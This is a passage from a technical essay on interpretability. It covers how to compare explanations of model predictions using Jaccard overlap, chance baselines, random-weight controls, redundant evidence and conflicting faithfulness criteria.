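| Naming the recipient | 67.7% and 73.0% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Grammar tests | 76.7% and 77.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Completing Python documentation | 89.0% and 88.0% | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.11 |

The grammar circuits have a higher node Jaccard similarity than the recipient circuits, but their overlap exceeds chance by fewer nodes. Only the Python documentation circuits have a node overlap well above what would be expected by chance for circuits of their size.

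Node scores are high partly because a node counts as selected if the circuit includes any of its edges, just as a phrase counts if it contains any selected word. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers, so a circuit with over a thousand edges is likely to include most of them. The search also did nothing to limit the number of nodes, as Chen and colleagues point out.

The edge score also needs a baseline. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, but the real ones share 96, even though the search discouraged overlap. That is far too many to be luck, so the circuits do have some connections in common. Chen and colleagues describe the edge overlap as close to chance, which is true in absolute terms, and more than nine-tenths of the edges in each circuit are missing from the other.

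Someone deciding which attention heads to monitor should compare nodes, while someone studying the route information takes should compare edges. Even finer units can lower the score further, as individual neurons did for the Gemma-2 circuits described earlier.

### Features with no common list

Some explanations have no shared units. If a researcher trains two sparse autoencoders on the same language model, each produces its own list of features in its own order, so feature 12 in one list has no connection with feature 12 in the other. Before computing J, the researcher has to decide which features in the two lists count as the same.

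One option is to match features by the sets of tokens on which they are active. Another is to match them by direction. Each feature corresponds to a vector in the model's internal activity, and the cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The two options can give different answers because features active on the same tokens may point in different directions, and features with the same direction may be active on different numbers of tokens.

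Either way, the researcher needs a threshold for counting two features as a match, and the threshold partly determines the result. Suppose two explanations select ten features each, from different autoencoders, and the best one-to-one matches have these cosine similarities: 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.71, 0.62, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. With a threshold of 0.9, three pairs match and J is 3/17, or 0.18. For the same two explanations, J is 0.43 with a threshold of 0.7, where six pairs match, and 0.54 with a threshold of 0.5, where seven do.

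The threshold for counting two features as the same should be higher than the similarity expected by chance, but chance doesn't determine how much higher. In a model with 768-dimensional activity, a feature's best match among 25,000 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. A similarity of 0.30 is well above that, but few researchers would call two features that similar the same.

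A great deal can be lost in the matching. Even with Mendoza-Smith's lenient threshold, 68% of the features in one standard autoencoder had no match in its twin with a different random seed. Suppose two explainers find exactly the same evidence, but each describes it with ten features from a different one of these autoencoders. If the selected features are typical, only about three of the ten will have a counterpart, and J will be about 0.19. The explainers wouldn't be to blame for the low score. (Features that matter to a prediction may be easier to match than average, so 0.19 is only a rough guide.)

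Autoencoders can also divide the same content differently. One might have a single feature for dogs, active on 100 tokens, while another has a feature for puppies, active on 30 of those tokens, and one for adult dogs, active on the other 70. The dog feature has a J of 0.7 with the adult feature and 0.3 with the puppy feature. One-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.5 therefore leaves the puppy feature without a match, although the dog feature is active on every token where the puppy feature is active, which containment would show.

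A researcher can avoid matching features between two explanations by converting both to a shared unit, such as the prompt words on which the selected features are active. The comparison then needs no matching threshold, but it can't distinguish two features that are active on the same word for different reasons.

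## What high overlap can and cannot show

Two explainers may select nearly the same units, even after a researcher allows for chance, set size and the choice of unit. This agreement does not by itself show that both explanations are right. Two witnesses who describe the same thief probably both saw him if they never spoke to each other and the description is unusual. Agreement between explainers is likewise stronger evidence when they reach it independently.

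Applied to explainers, this argument has two premises: the explainers don't tend to make the same mistakes, and they overlap more than they would from chance and the input alone. The conclusion is that the match is most likely due to both having described the model correctly.

When two explainers pick the same word, the chance that the word is right depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose that one word in a 100-word text decides the prediction, and that two independent explainers each have a 50% chance of picking it. If a wrong explainer picks any of the other 99 words at random, two wrong explainers almost never pick the same word, so a word that both pick is right 99% of the time. If a wrong explainer instead has a 60% chance of picking the longest word in the text, a match is right only 73% of the time. If the second explainer is a copy of the first, they always match,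 and the match is right 50% of the time, the same as for one explainer alone.

### Explainers that make the same mistakes

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always run several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

The researchers then compared six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their tabular data described 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, and 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 each. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients. But the methods in each pair disagreed strongly with those in the other.

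The formulas alone would produce this pattern in a simple model. Suppose a risk score adds the number of open loans to three times the number of missed payments, and an applicant has ten loans and one missed payment. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give missed payments a 3 and loans a 1, so missed payments rank first. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero give missed payments a 3 and loans a 10, so loans rank first. All four methods describe the model correctly, and they agree or disagree only because of how they define importance.

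Explainers that look unrelated can also be mathematically similar. LIME uses only the model's outputs, while SmoothGrad uses its gradients. But if LIME altered a row of numbers by adding Gaussian noise and weighted every altered copy equally, its coefficients would converge on SmoothGrad's scores for the same noise as the number of copies grew. This is because the slope of the best-fitting linear model equals the average gradient. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju that treats all six of these explainers as simple approximations of the model around an input. They differ in which altered inputs they consider and in how they measure the approximation's error.

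Some of the agreement that Krishna and colleagues found on the defendants was also no better than chance. They report that explainers scored slightly higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement (the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order) than on their other measures, but random rankings would too. By chance, feature agreement averages 0.71 when five of seven features are selected, as calculated earlier, and pairwise rank agreement averages 0.50. Rank agreement averages only 0.14, and Spearman correlation averages 0.

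Chance doesn't explain all of the agreement, though. Random rankings have a rank agreement of 0.14 at every k, but the explainers' rank agreement fell as k grew. The explainers must therefore have matched more often on the top ranks than on lower ones.

Krishna and colleagues also explained how a recurrent network classified 7,600 news texts. They compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Plain gradients and Gradient × Input had a feature agreement of 0.61, which corresponds to an average J of at least 0.44. Choosing the words at random from a 44-word text would give a J of about 0.14. The same two methods had disagreed strongly on the tabular data, so how much two methods agree can depend on the type of data.

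People can also create agreement by choosing which explainers to keep. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 32% of cases, they said they chose one because it matched their intuition better. If an analyst drops every explainer that gives surprising results, the rest will tend to agree, whether or not they are right.

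More recent comparisons have looked for families of explainers in language models. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, ran five explainers on a model that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. They compared the top 20 tokens for one abstract per category. SHAP and LIME had the highest average J, at 0.31, followed by Input × Gradient and Attention × Gradient at 0.30. SHAP and Attention × Gradient had the lowest, at 0.19. The average over all pairs was 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of 20 from a 200-token abstract. (Repeated tokens may have made some sets smaller, since the published scores include a J of 0.50, which is impossible for two sets of 20.)

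The researchers conclude that explainers agree most within families, but five abstracts are weak evidence for this. The J between SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 across the five. The conclusion also depends on how the explainers are grouped. The researchers treat occlusion, which masks one token at a time, as separate from SHAP and LIME. If we put all three in one family because they all work by altering the text, the average J is 0.28 within families and 0.26 between them.

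Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found clearer families among methods that rank a model's training documents by how much each contributed to an output. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, they ran 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Four methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two compare text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and three compare documents by the words they share.

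Schoenegger and Roth didn't use J. One of their tests takes two documents and uses one method's scores to predict which document another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family, while guessing would give 50%. The test can overstate agreement because it learns the direction of the relationship separately for each case, so a method that exactly reversed another's ranking would count as a perfect predictor. When they correlated complete rankings instead, only the two embedding methods stood out as a family.

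### Overlap that doesn't come from the model

Those two embedding methods take their embeddings from separate models, not the one they are supposed to explain, and the word-comparison methods use only the text of the documents. Yet the only pairs from different families with an accuracy above 65% combined an embedding method with a word-comparison method. Texts with similar meanings tend to share words, so these methods would agree regardless of what the model had learned from the documents.

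The medical abstracts may have a similar problem. All five explainers selected "metastatic" in the cancer abstract and "liver" in the digestive one. But the model classified each abstract by comparing it with written descriptions of the categories, and those descriptions contain both words. A program that only looked for shared words would have found them too. Matching words can't explain all of the agreement, because all five explainers also selected "flap" in the nervous system abstract, and that category's description doesn't contain the word.

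One way to check for this is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones and rerun the explainers on the same input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls of this kind for interpretability research in general. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested.

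In the paper's language-model example, researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a version of BERT with random weights, then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity. The classifier predicted better than chance whether the reviews were positive, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and some of that difference survives in a random network. The paper also cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the model's weights.

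For overlap, this control should compare the set explainer A selects for the trained model with the set explainer B selects for the scrambled one. Both explainers then keep their usual biases and receive the same input, but they explain different computations. Running both explainers on the scrambled model gives a worse baseline, because a network with random weights still computes something, and two accurate explainers should agree about that too.

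Suppose J is 0.45 when explainers A and B both explain the trained model. If J is still 0.40 when B explains the scrambled model instead, nearly all of the overlap comes from the input, the architecture or the explainers' own tendencies. If J falls to 0.08, most of the overlap depends on what the model has learned.

The researcher should repeat this with several sets of random weights. Twenty are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, because the lowest possible p-value with 20 is 1/21. The researcher can also randomise only part of the model. If they keep the trained word embeddings and randomise every later layer, for example, any remaining overlap might come from the embeddings.

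Explainers can pass this control and still share a mistake. For example, where a model's output has levelled off, plain gradients and Gradient × Input both give a score of zero to the feature that made the output rise, as described earlier. Both might therefore leave out that feature and select the same less important ones. Scrambling the weights would remove the flat region and lower the overlap. The control would then correctly show that the overlap depends on the trained model, even though both explanations are wrong.

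### The same set for different rules

Two explainers may both correctly identify which features the model used but differ on how those features affected its output. One of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial of a loan and another in which it counted against denial. Nineteen of the 25 interviewees said they would treat a difference in sign as a disagreement, but J ignores sign.

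The earlier toy model showed that "both are needed" and "either is enough" can produce the same selected set and even the same weights. Those are not the only possibilities. Suppose a model uses two facts, a bankruptcy and a missed payment, and rejects an applicant who has both. Five rules fit this decision and depend on both facts:

| The model rejects applicants | Both | Bankruptcy only | Missed payment only | Neither |
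|---|---|---|---|---|
| only if they have both | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| if they have at least one | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| if they have both or neither | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| unless they have only a bankruptcy | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| unless they have only a missed payment | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

A bank would never write the last three rules, but a model might learn one from unusual data, and people often explain models to find rules like that. The correct list of facts is the same for all five rules, so two explainers could have a J of 1 while describing any two of them. There are 109 such rules with three facts and 32,297 with four.

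A researcher can distinguish the rules by running the model on altered applicants. Two facts have only four combinations, which are the columns of the table. Ten facts have 1,024, so a researcher would usually have to choose the most important ones to test. Removing one fact at a time is the most useful test for the rejected applicant, because it shows whether paying off the missed payment would change the decision.

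### Circuits that overlap but don't work

A circuit can fail even if it matches a working one almost perfectly. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, and every route through it ends with the same edge to the output. If a second circuit replaces that edge with an irrelevant one, J is 99/101, or 0.98, but the second circuit can't produce the answer.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found a milder version of this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG shared many nodes with circuits that earlier researchers had found through causal experiments, but the EAP circuits were less faithful to the model than the EAP-IG circuits. Hanna et al. concluded that people who use circuits to compare mechanisms should measure faithfulness rather than overlap.

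Overlap with a reference is more informative when the reference is known to be correct. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) tested its explainer, Edge Pruning, on two small transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a known program into a network. One program reverses a list, and the other calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Edge Pruning recovered the true circuit perfectly in both. Nobody has such a reference for an ordinary language model, because its circuits come from training rather than from a known program.

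Bhaskar and colleagues measured overlap in a larger model, CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and also tested what the circuits do. They studied how the model evaluates expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and found one circuit for prompts that explain the task and another for prompts that give examples of it. Each circuit has at most about 0.04% of the model's edges. The larger circuit contains 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, compared with about 0.04% expected by chance.

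Each circuit also performed well on the other's type of prompt, and a circuit made only of the shared edges performed significantly above chance. This second result is better evidence than the overlap alone, because it shows that the shared edges can partly perform the task by themselves. Researchers could apply the same two tests to circuits that different explainers find for the same task.

### Training a model so that its explainers agree

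Agreement is weaker evidence if someone has trained the model to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks this way on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, adding a penalty for low correlation between the scores from plain gradients and those from Integrated Gradients.

On the California housing data, the pairwise rank agreement between these two explainers rose from 87% to 96% on new examples. Agreement also rose between explainers not used in training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. The networks lost between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points of accuracy across the three datasets, but all remained more accurate than a linear model.

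The researchers tested whether the explainers now agreed only because their explanations had become meaningless. They doubled the number of features by adding columns of random numbers, then counted how often at least one of these columns appeared in an explainer's top five. If the explainers ranked columns at random, this would happen more than 98% of the time.

| Explainer and dataset | Ordinary training | Trained for agreement |
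|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, bank marketing | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| LIME, electricity prices | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| SHAP, electricity prices | 16.0% | 9.5% |
| LIME, California housing | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| SHAP, California housing | 8.7% | 20.4% |

Across the 18 combinations of explainer and dataset, the share fell in twelve, rose in five and stayed at zero in one. All five increases were on the housing data, where SHAP's share more than doubled. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that their training doesn't corrupt the explanations. Their evidence generally supports this, but the housing data are a reason for caution. The control also detects only one kind of failure, so an explainer could rank every junk column last and still put the real columns in the wrong order.

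The training changes the model but not the explainers. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients agree more closely when the slope at an input is similar to the average slope along the path to it, which is one reason to expect the training to produce more nearly linear models. The researchers confirmed that it did. But when they made models more nearly linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, agreement hardly improved, so linearity alone can't explain the result.

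Explainers may well be more accurate on models trained for agreement, because a simpler function is easier to approximate. Their agreement can't show this, because the training rewards agreement whether or not the explanations are accurate. The increase in agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME is somewhat better evidence, since neither was used in the training, but they too approximate the model around the input. A company that presents agreement between explainers as a reason to trust its model should therefore disclose whether it trained the model for agreement, and should test the explanations another way.

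### Agreement between different kinds of explainer

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* argues that agreement between explainers can still serve as a cautious substitute for a direct measure of faithfulness. The argument comes from reproducibility in science, where a finding is more likely to be correct if researchers confirm it by different means. If one explainer disagrees with most of the others, the majority is more likely to be right, although all of them could be wrong.

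The researchers warn that some explainers agree by design, and their results show why this matters. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and a combination of the two gave about 10% of their top-four places to punctuation. The punctuation could hardly have helped the model, which had to judge the relationship between two sentences that normally both end in a full stop. SHAP, LIME and plain gradients preferred other kinds of words, and agreed more with other explainers and with the words people had marked as important. But matching people's choices is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

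SHAP and LIME agreed more than any other pair, with a J of 0.56, compared with about 0.13 when the researchers shuffled the scores. Plain gradients had a J of 0.36 with one of these two methods. This lower score may be the better evidence because SHAP and LIME both rely on removing words and observing the output, so they could share an error when missing words confuse the model. Plain gradients are computed without removing words, so they are less likely to share that error.

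The reliability of a majority vote depends on which explainers the researcher selects. Adding five more variants of Gradient × Input would put SHAP and LIME in the minority without changing the model or the existing explanations. Giving each family of explainers one vote would be fairer, but researchers can disagree about which explainers belong together, as the medical abstracts showed.

The same paper builds on a claim by Jain and Wallace (2019) that faithful explanations based on attention weights should agree with other explanations. If so, disagreement is a warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness because unfaithful explanations can agree too. Disagreement is also a warning sign only if the explainers measure the same thing. In the risk score based on missed payments and open loans, plain gradients and Gradient × Input ranked different features first, although both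 were correct.

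## Why two correct explanations can have low overlap

Two explanations of the same prediction can have a low J for four main reasons. One of the explainers may be wrong. The model may have more evidence than it needs, so that each explainer finds a different part of it. The explainers may be designed to answer different questions about the model. Finally, noise, set sizes or the choice of unit may lower the score, as earlier sections described. If the evidence is redundant or the questions differ, both explanations can be correct, and a low J isn't evidence against either.

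### Two routes to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example of redundancy. A network's input, X, is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

Suppose one explainer returns the circuit {A} and another returns {B}. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. With B set to 0, the output equals A, which equals X, so {A} passes. {B} passes for the same reason. Both circuits reproduce the network's output, but their Jaccard similarity is 0. The circuit {A, B} also passes, and its Jaccard similarity with each smaller circuit is 0.5.

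Asking for the smallest circuit that works doesn't help. It rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that contains both routes, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Because the two nodes are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

Changing one node at a time does help. The table shows the outputs of the full network and each circuit after such a change.

| Change | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
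|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

The circuit {B} leaves out A, so when a researcher sets A to 1 and X is 0, the circuit outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1 instead. Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. Comparing the network with the circuits is essential because removing either node alone from the full network doesn't change its output, so an explainer that scored nodes by removing them one at a time would give both a score of zero.

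The paper recommends that researchers who have run only the standard test report that either route is enough, instead of picking one. It also acknowledges that its example is easy, because the reader already knows which nodes to change. In a large network, some routes may operate only in certain contexts, and finding the changes that separate them is an open problem.

### How many sufficient sets there can be

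In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) studied decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. They define a sufficient reason as a set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. This requirement is stricter than the one for the minimal sufficient subsets described earlier, which only have to preserve the decision when the other features are masked.

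Their example is a decision tree that recognises orchids of the genus Cattleya from four features: fragrant flowers, large flowers, one or two leaves, and sympodial growth, in which new shoots sprout from older ones. A plant with all four has two sufficient reasons. One consists of fragrance and sympodial growth, and the other of large flowers, one or two leaves, and sympodial growth. Each guarantees the classification, but they share only one of the four features, so J is 0.25.

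The number of sufficient reasons can grow very quickly. Suppose a lender asks for one document from each of ten pairs, such as a passport or a driving licence, and an applicant sends in all twenty. A sufficient reason for accepting the application contains one document from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. Two picked at random have an average J of about 0.35, compared with 0.34 for two random sets of ten documents. Correct explanations of this decision therefore overlap about as much as random sets of the same size. For each explanation, the other ten documents are also a sufficient reason, and the two have no documents in common.

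Audemard and colleagues prove that even the number of smallest-size sufficient reasons can grow exponentially. For one image of a handwritten digit, they counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons and show two that differ on many pixels. This is probably an extreme case because pixels are very fine units, and a table with a dozen columns can't have nearly as many sufficient reasons.

For a decision tree, a computer can quickly find the features that appear in every sufficient reason and those that appear in at least one. A researcher can use these two lists to check each explainer on its own. If an explainer is meant to return sufficient reasons, its set must contain every feature on the first list (sympodial growth, for the orchid) and only features on the second. Two explainers can both pass this check even when the J between their sets is low.

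Cooper and Amgoud (2024) point out in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that dependencies between features add further sufficient reasons. One of their abstract examples can be restated as an exam with ten questions, where an eleventh column records a pass if at least five answers are right. A model admits every student with a pass and ignores the other columns. If a student has ten right answers, any five of them guarantee a pass and therefore admission. This gives 252 sufficient reasons made of five answers each, and one made of the pass alone. The 252 are logically correct, but none of them includes the pass column, which is the only one the model uses.

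Cooper and Amgoud solve this by keeping the explanations that apply to the most cases. Every admitted student has a pass, but only some got any particular five questions right, so only the pass remains. This works when one explanation covers all the cases that another does. It wouldn't reduce the 1,024 sets of documents, because no set covers all the applicants that another covers.

### Searching for more than one set

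Most explainers that look for a sufficient subset stop when they find one, but Carter and colleagues look for more. After finding a subset with the masking procedure described earlier, they mask all of it and search the remaining features for another. They repeat this until the remaining features no longer support the decision.

The search returns separate subsets if each is enough for the decision, and one combined subset if the model needs them all, as with the "either" and "both" rules in the earlier toy model. In one beer review that a neural network rated positive for aroma, Carter and colleagues found three subsets that share no positions in the text. Three explainers could each return a different one, and every pair would have a J of 0.

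When such a collection is available, a researcher should compare another explainer's set with every subset in it. Suppose the collection has three subsets of four words, and the other explainer returns exactly the second. Its J is 0 with the first subset and 1 with the second. If the researcher pools all twelve words, J is 0.33, but the containment of the explainer's set in the pool is 1. If the researcher reports the highest J across the subsets, random sets used as a baseline need the same number of attempts, as they do when the researcher reports the best of many cut-offs.

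Low overlap with a sufficient subset can also reveal a weakness in an explanation. Carter and colleagues took the top words from LIME and Integrated Gradients, keeping as many as their own sufficient subset contained. These selections often fell far short of the decision threshold. When they instead added words until each selection reached the threshold, the selections were significantly larger than the sufficient subset. Neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients guarantees sufficiency, so this counts against the selections only if someone presents them as sufficient.

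### Explainers that answer different questions

Carter and colleagues' search can't find two subsets that share a word, because it masks each subset before looking for the next. Camburu and colleagues describe a made-up model that rates a beer's taste by the strongest positive word used to describe it. In the review "Tastes good, refreshing," the words "good" and "refreshing" are both worth 0.6, so the rating is 0.6 whether the model sees either word or both.

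The three-word review has two minimal sufficient subsets, {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}. Their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.33, the lowest possible for two-word sets drawn from three words. A Shapley explainer gives 0.4 to "Tastes" and 0.1 to each of the others, so its set contains all three words, and its J with either subset is 0.67. All three explanations are correct, but each omits something. The Shapley values don't show whether the model needs both "good" and "refreshing" or only one of them, and the subset {"Tastes", "good"} doesn't show that "refreshing" could replace "good".

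The two kinds of explainer can disagree even when they select the same number of words. In another of Camburu and colleagues' examples, a beer has an amazing appearance (+1), a good smell (+0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), and the model adds these up to 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, because the smell and the taste cancel out. The two words with the highest Shapley values are "amazing" (0.52) and "good" (0.40), while "appearance" is fifth out of six (0.12). The two pairs share only "amazing", so J is 0.33. The minimal subset is better for a reader who wants to know which words were enough for this rating, but only the Shapley values show that the bad taste counted ("bad" has −0.23).

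A third kind of explainer produces contrastive explanations, which Audemard and colleagues define as minimal sets of features that someone could change to reverse the decision. The orchid's three contrastive explanations are sympodial growth alone, fragrance with the number of leaves, and fragrance with large flowers. The Jaccard similarity between one of these and one of the orchid's sufficient reasons ranges from 0.25 to 0.5.

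Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations can also differ greatly in size. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with at least one of ten faults, and an applicant has all ten. Each fault is a sufficient reason by itself, but the contrastive explanation contains all ten, because the applicant would have to correct every one to be accepted. J is 1/10, the highest possible value for sets of those sizes. If the lender instead rejected only people with all ten faults, the sufficient reason would contain ten faults and each contrastive explanation only one, so J would again be 1/10.

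J can't be 0 between a correct sufficient reason and a correct contrastive explanation of the same decision. If they shared no feature, someone could make the contrastive changes without touching the sufficient reason. The decision would then have to change, because the contrastive changes were made, and also stay the same, because the sufficient reason was intact. A J of 0 therefore proves that at least one of the explanations is wrong. This argument holds only for sufficient reasons in Audemard and colleagues' strict sense, not for subsets that a researcher has tested with only one kind of mask.

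### Whether faithfulness tests can pick a winner

When two explainers disagree, comparing their faithfulness scores doesn't always show which one to trust. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*. They asked the ChatGPT of that time to classify 100 sentences from film reviews, state its confidence and score the importance of every word. They compared these self-explanations with LIME and occlusion explanations, which they computed from changes in the model's stated confidence. The table shows the results when ChatGPT classified each sentence before explaining it.

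| Explainer | Drop after removing important words (higher is better) | Drop after keeping only important words (lower is better) | Decisions reversed by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

No explainer scored best throughout, and the scores were also close when ChatGPT gave its explanation first. Yet every pair of explainers differed greatly in which words they treated as important.

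Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may not be sensitive enough to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that all three explainers may be mediocre and a much better explanation may exist. Reviews may also contain redundant words. The model gave the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a score of 0.90. The score was still 0.80 when only "One of the" and "movies" remained, and it fell to 0.50 when the researchers removed "One" as well. Huang and colleagues think the model may fill in missing words as if they were typing errors. Whether the words are redundant or the model fills them in, many different sets of words could pass the same test.

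Ties probably contributed to the disagreement too. Removing a single word often left the stated confidence unchanged, so occlusion gave a score of zero to 54.5% of words, or 82.6% when ChatGPT explained first. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, so about eight words per sentence had a nonzero score, or about three when ChatGPT explained first. Any occlusion ranking of the remaining words is arbitrary because their scores are tied at zero.

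Later studies have mostly asked related questions instead of repeating this experiment on newer models. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) removed the words that a model had named as important and counted the explanation as unfaithful if the model could still make its prediction. The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. For classifying reviews, lists of important words were the most faithful type for Mistral but not for Llama 2 or Falcon 40B.

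This test is harsh when the input contains redundant evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either word may be enough for the model's prediction. When the model's explanation lists only "superb", removing that word would not change the prediction. The explanation is incomplete, but "superb" is still real evidence.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared two kinds of self-explanation from the same model when it decided whether two records describe the same thing. One kind scored the importance of each feature, and the other proposed changes that would reverse the decision. Agreement between them was low for ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1, and higher for Claude 4.6. Even perfect explanations of these two kinds can overlap little, so the low agreement doesn't show that either one was wrong.

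Faithfulness tests can also contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four features and a score of 20 for the input being explained. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The paper tests three explanations of this score by three common criteria. One criterion, infidelity, is in this example the average squared gap between the importance an explanation gives a feature and the drop in score from removing that feature alone.

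| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop after keeping only these two (lower is better) | Drop after removing these two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. The one that scores best on infidelity and the one that scores best on removal have no top features in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. The example has no noise or measurement error, so better testing wouldn't produce a single winner.

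Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a list of features doesn't specify a claim. It could mean that the model depends on these features, or that they are enough to produce its output. A researcher has to choose a meaning based on the explanation's purpose, and can then test which explanation fits it better.

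American lenders must send rejected applicants a notice giving the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by a version of the Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. A notice that ranked factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would therefore list those two instead, and its Jaccard similarity with the Shapley notice would be 0.

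Neither notice lists the best pair of factors for an applicant who can correct two. Correcting late payments and either credit history or credit use lowers the log-odds by 7. Correcting both factors on the Shapley notice lowers them by 5.5, and correcting both on the other notice lowers them by only 4, because the second correction adds nothing.

Shanklin and colleagues think a notice should help people find errors and improve their applications, which counts against the Shapley ranking here. But they don't recommend ranking by single corrections as a general rule. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so ranking by single corrections would give neither factor any credit.

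### Testing the sets alone and together

A researcher can often distinguish redundancy from error by running the model with different parts of the input masked. The researcher keeps only A's set, then only B's, then removes each set in turn from the full input, and finally removes both. It also helps to keep both sets and mask everything else. The table shows whether the model's decision should stay the same in each case, if the sets have no units in common.

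| Situation | Keep only A | Keep only B | Keep both | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either set is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only A's set is evidence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The model needs both sets | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Neither set is evidence | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

J is 0 in all four rows. In the first row, both explainers found real evidence, and the complete explanation is that either set is enough. In the second, explainer B is wrong. In the third, each explainer found half of what the model needs. Each half is a correct contrastive explanation if masking it counts as a change, but neither half is a sufficient explanation.

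If the decision stays the same in every column, the model may have a third source of evidence, which a search like Carter and colleagues' could find, or it may make this decision by default, even when everything is masked. It is worth first running the model on a completely masked input to tell which is the case. Carter and colleagues' algorithm returns no subsets for default decisions.

When the sets share units, the researcher should remove only the units they don't share. In "Tastes good, refreshing", both minimal subsets contain "Tastes", so removing either whole subset makes it look indispensable. Removing only "good" or only "refreshing" leaves the rating at 0.6, but removing both lowers it to 0, as expected when evidence is redundant.

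Large sets of words again need random sets of the same size as a control. Keeping most of a text often preserves the model's decision, and removing most of it often reverses the decision, regardless of which words the explainer selected.

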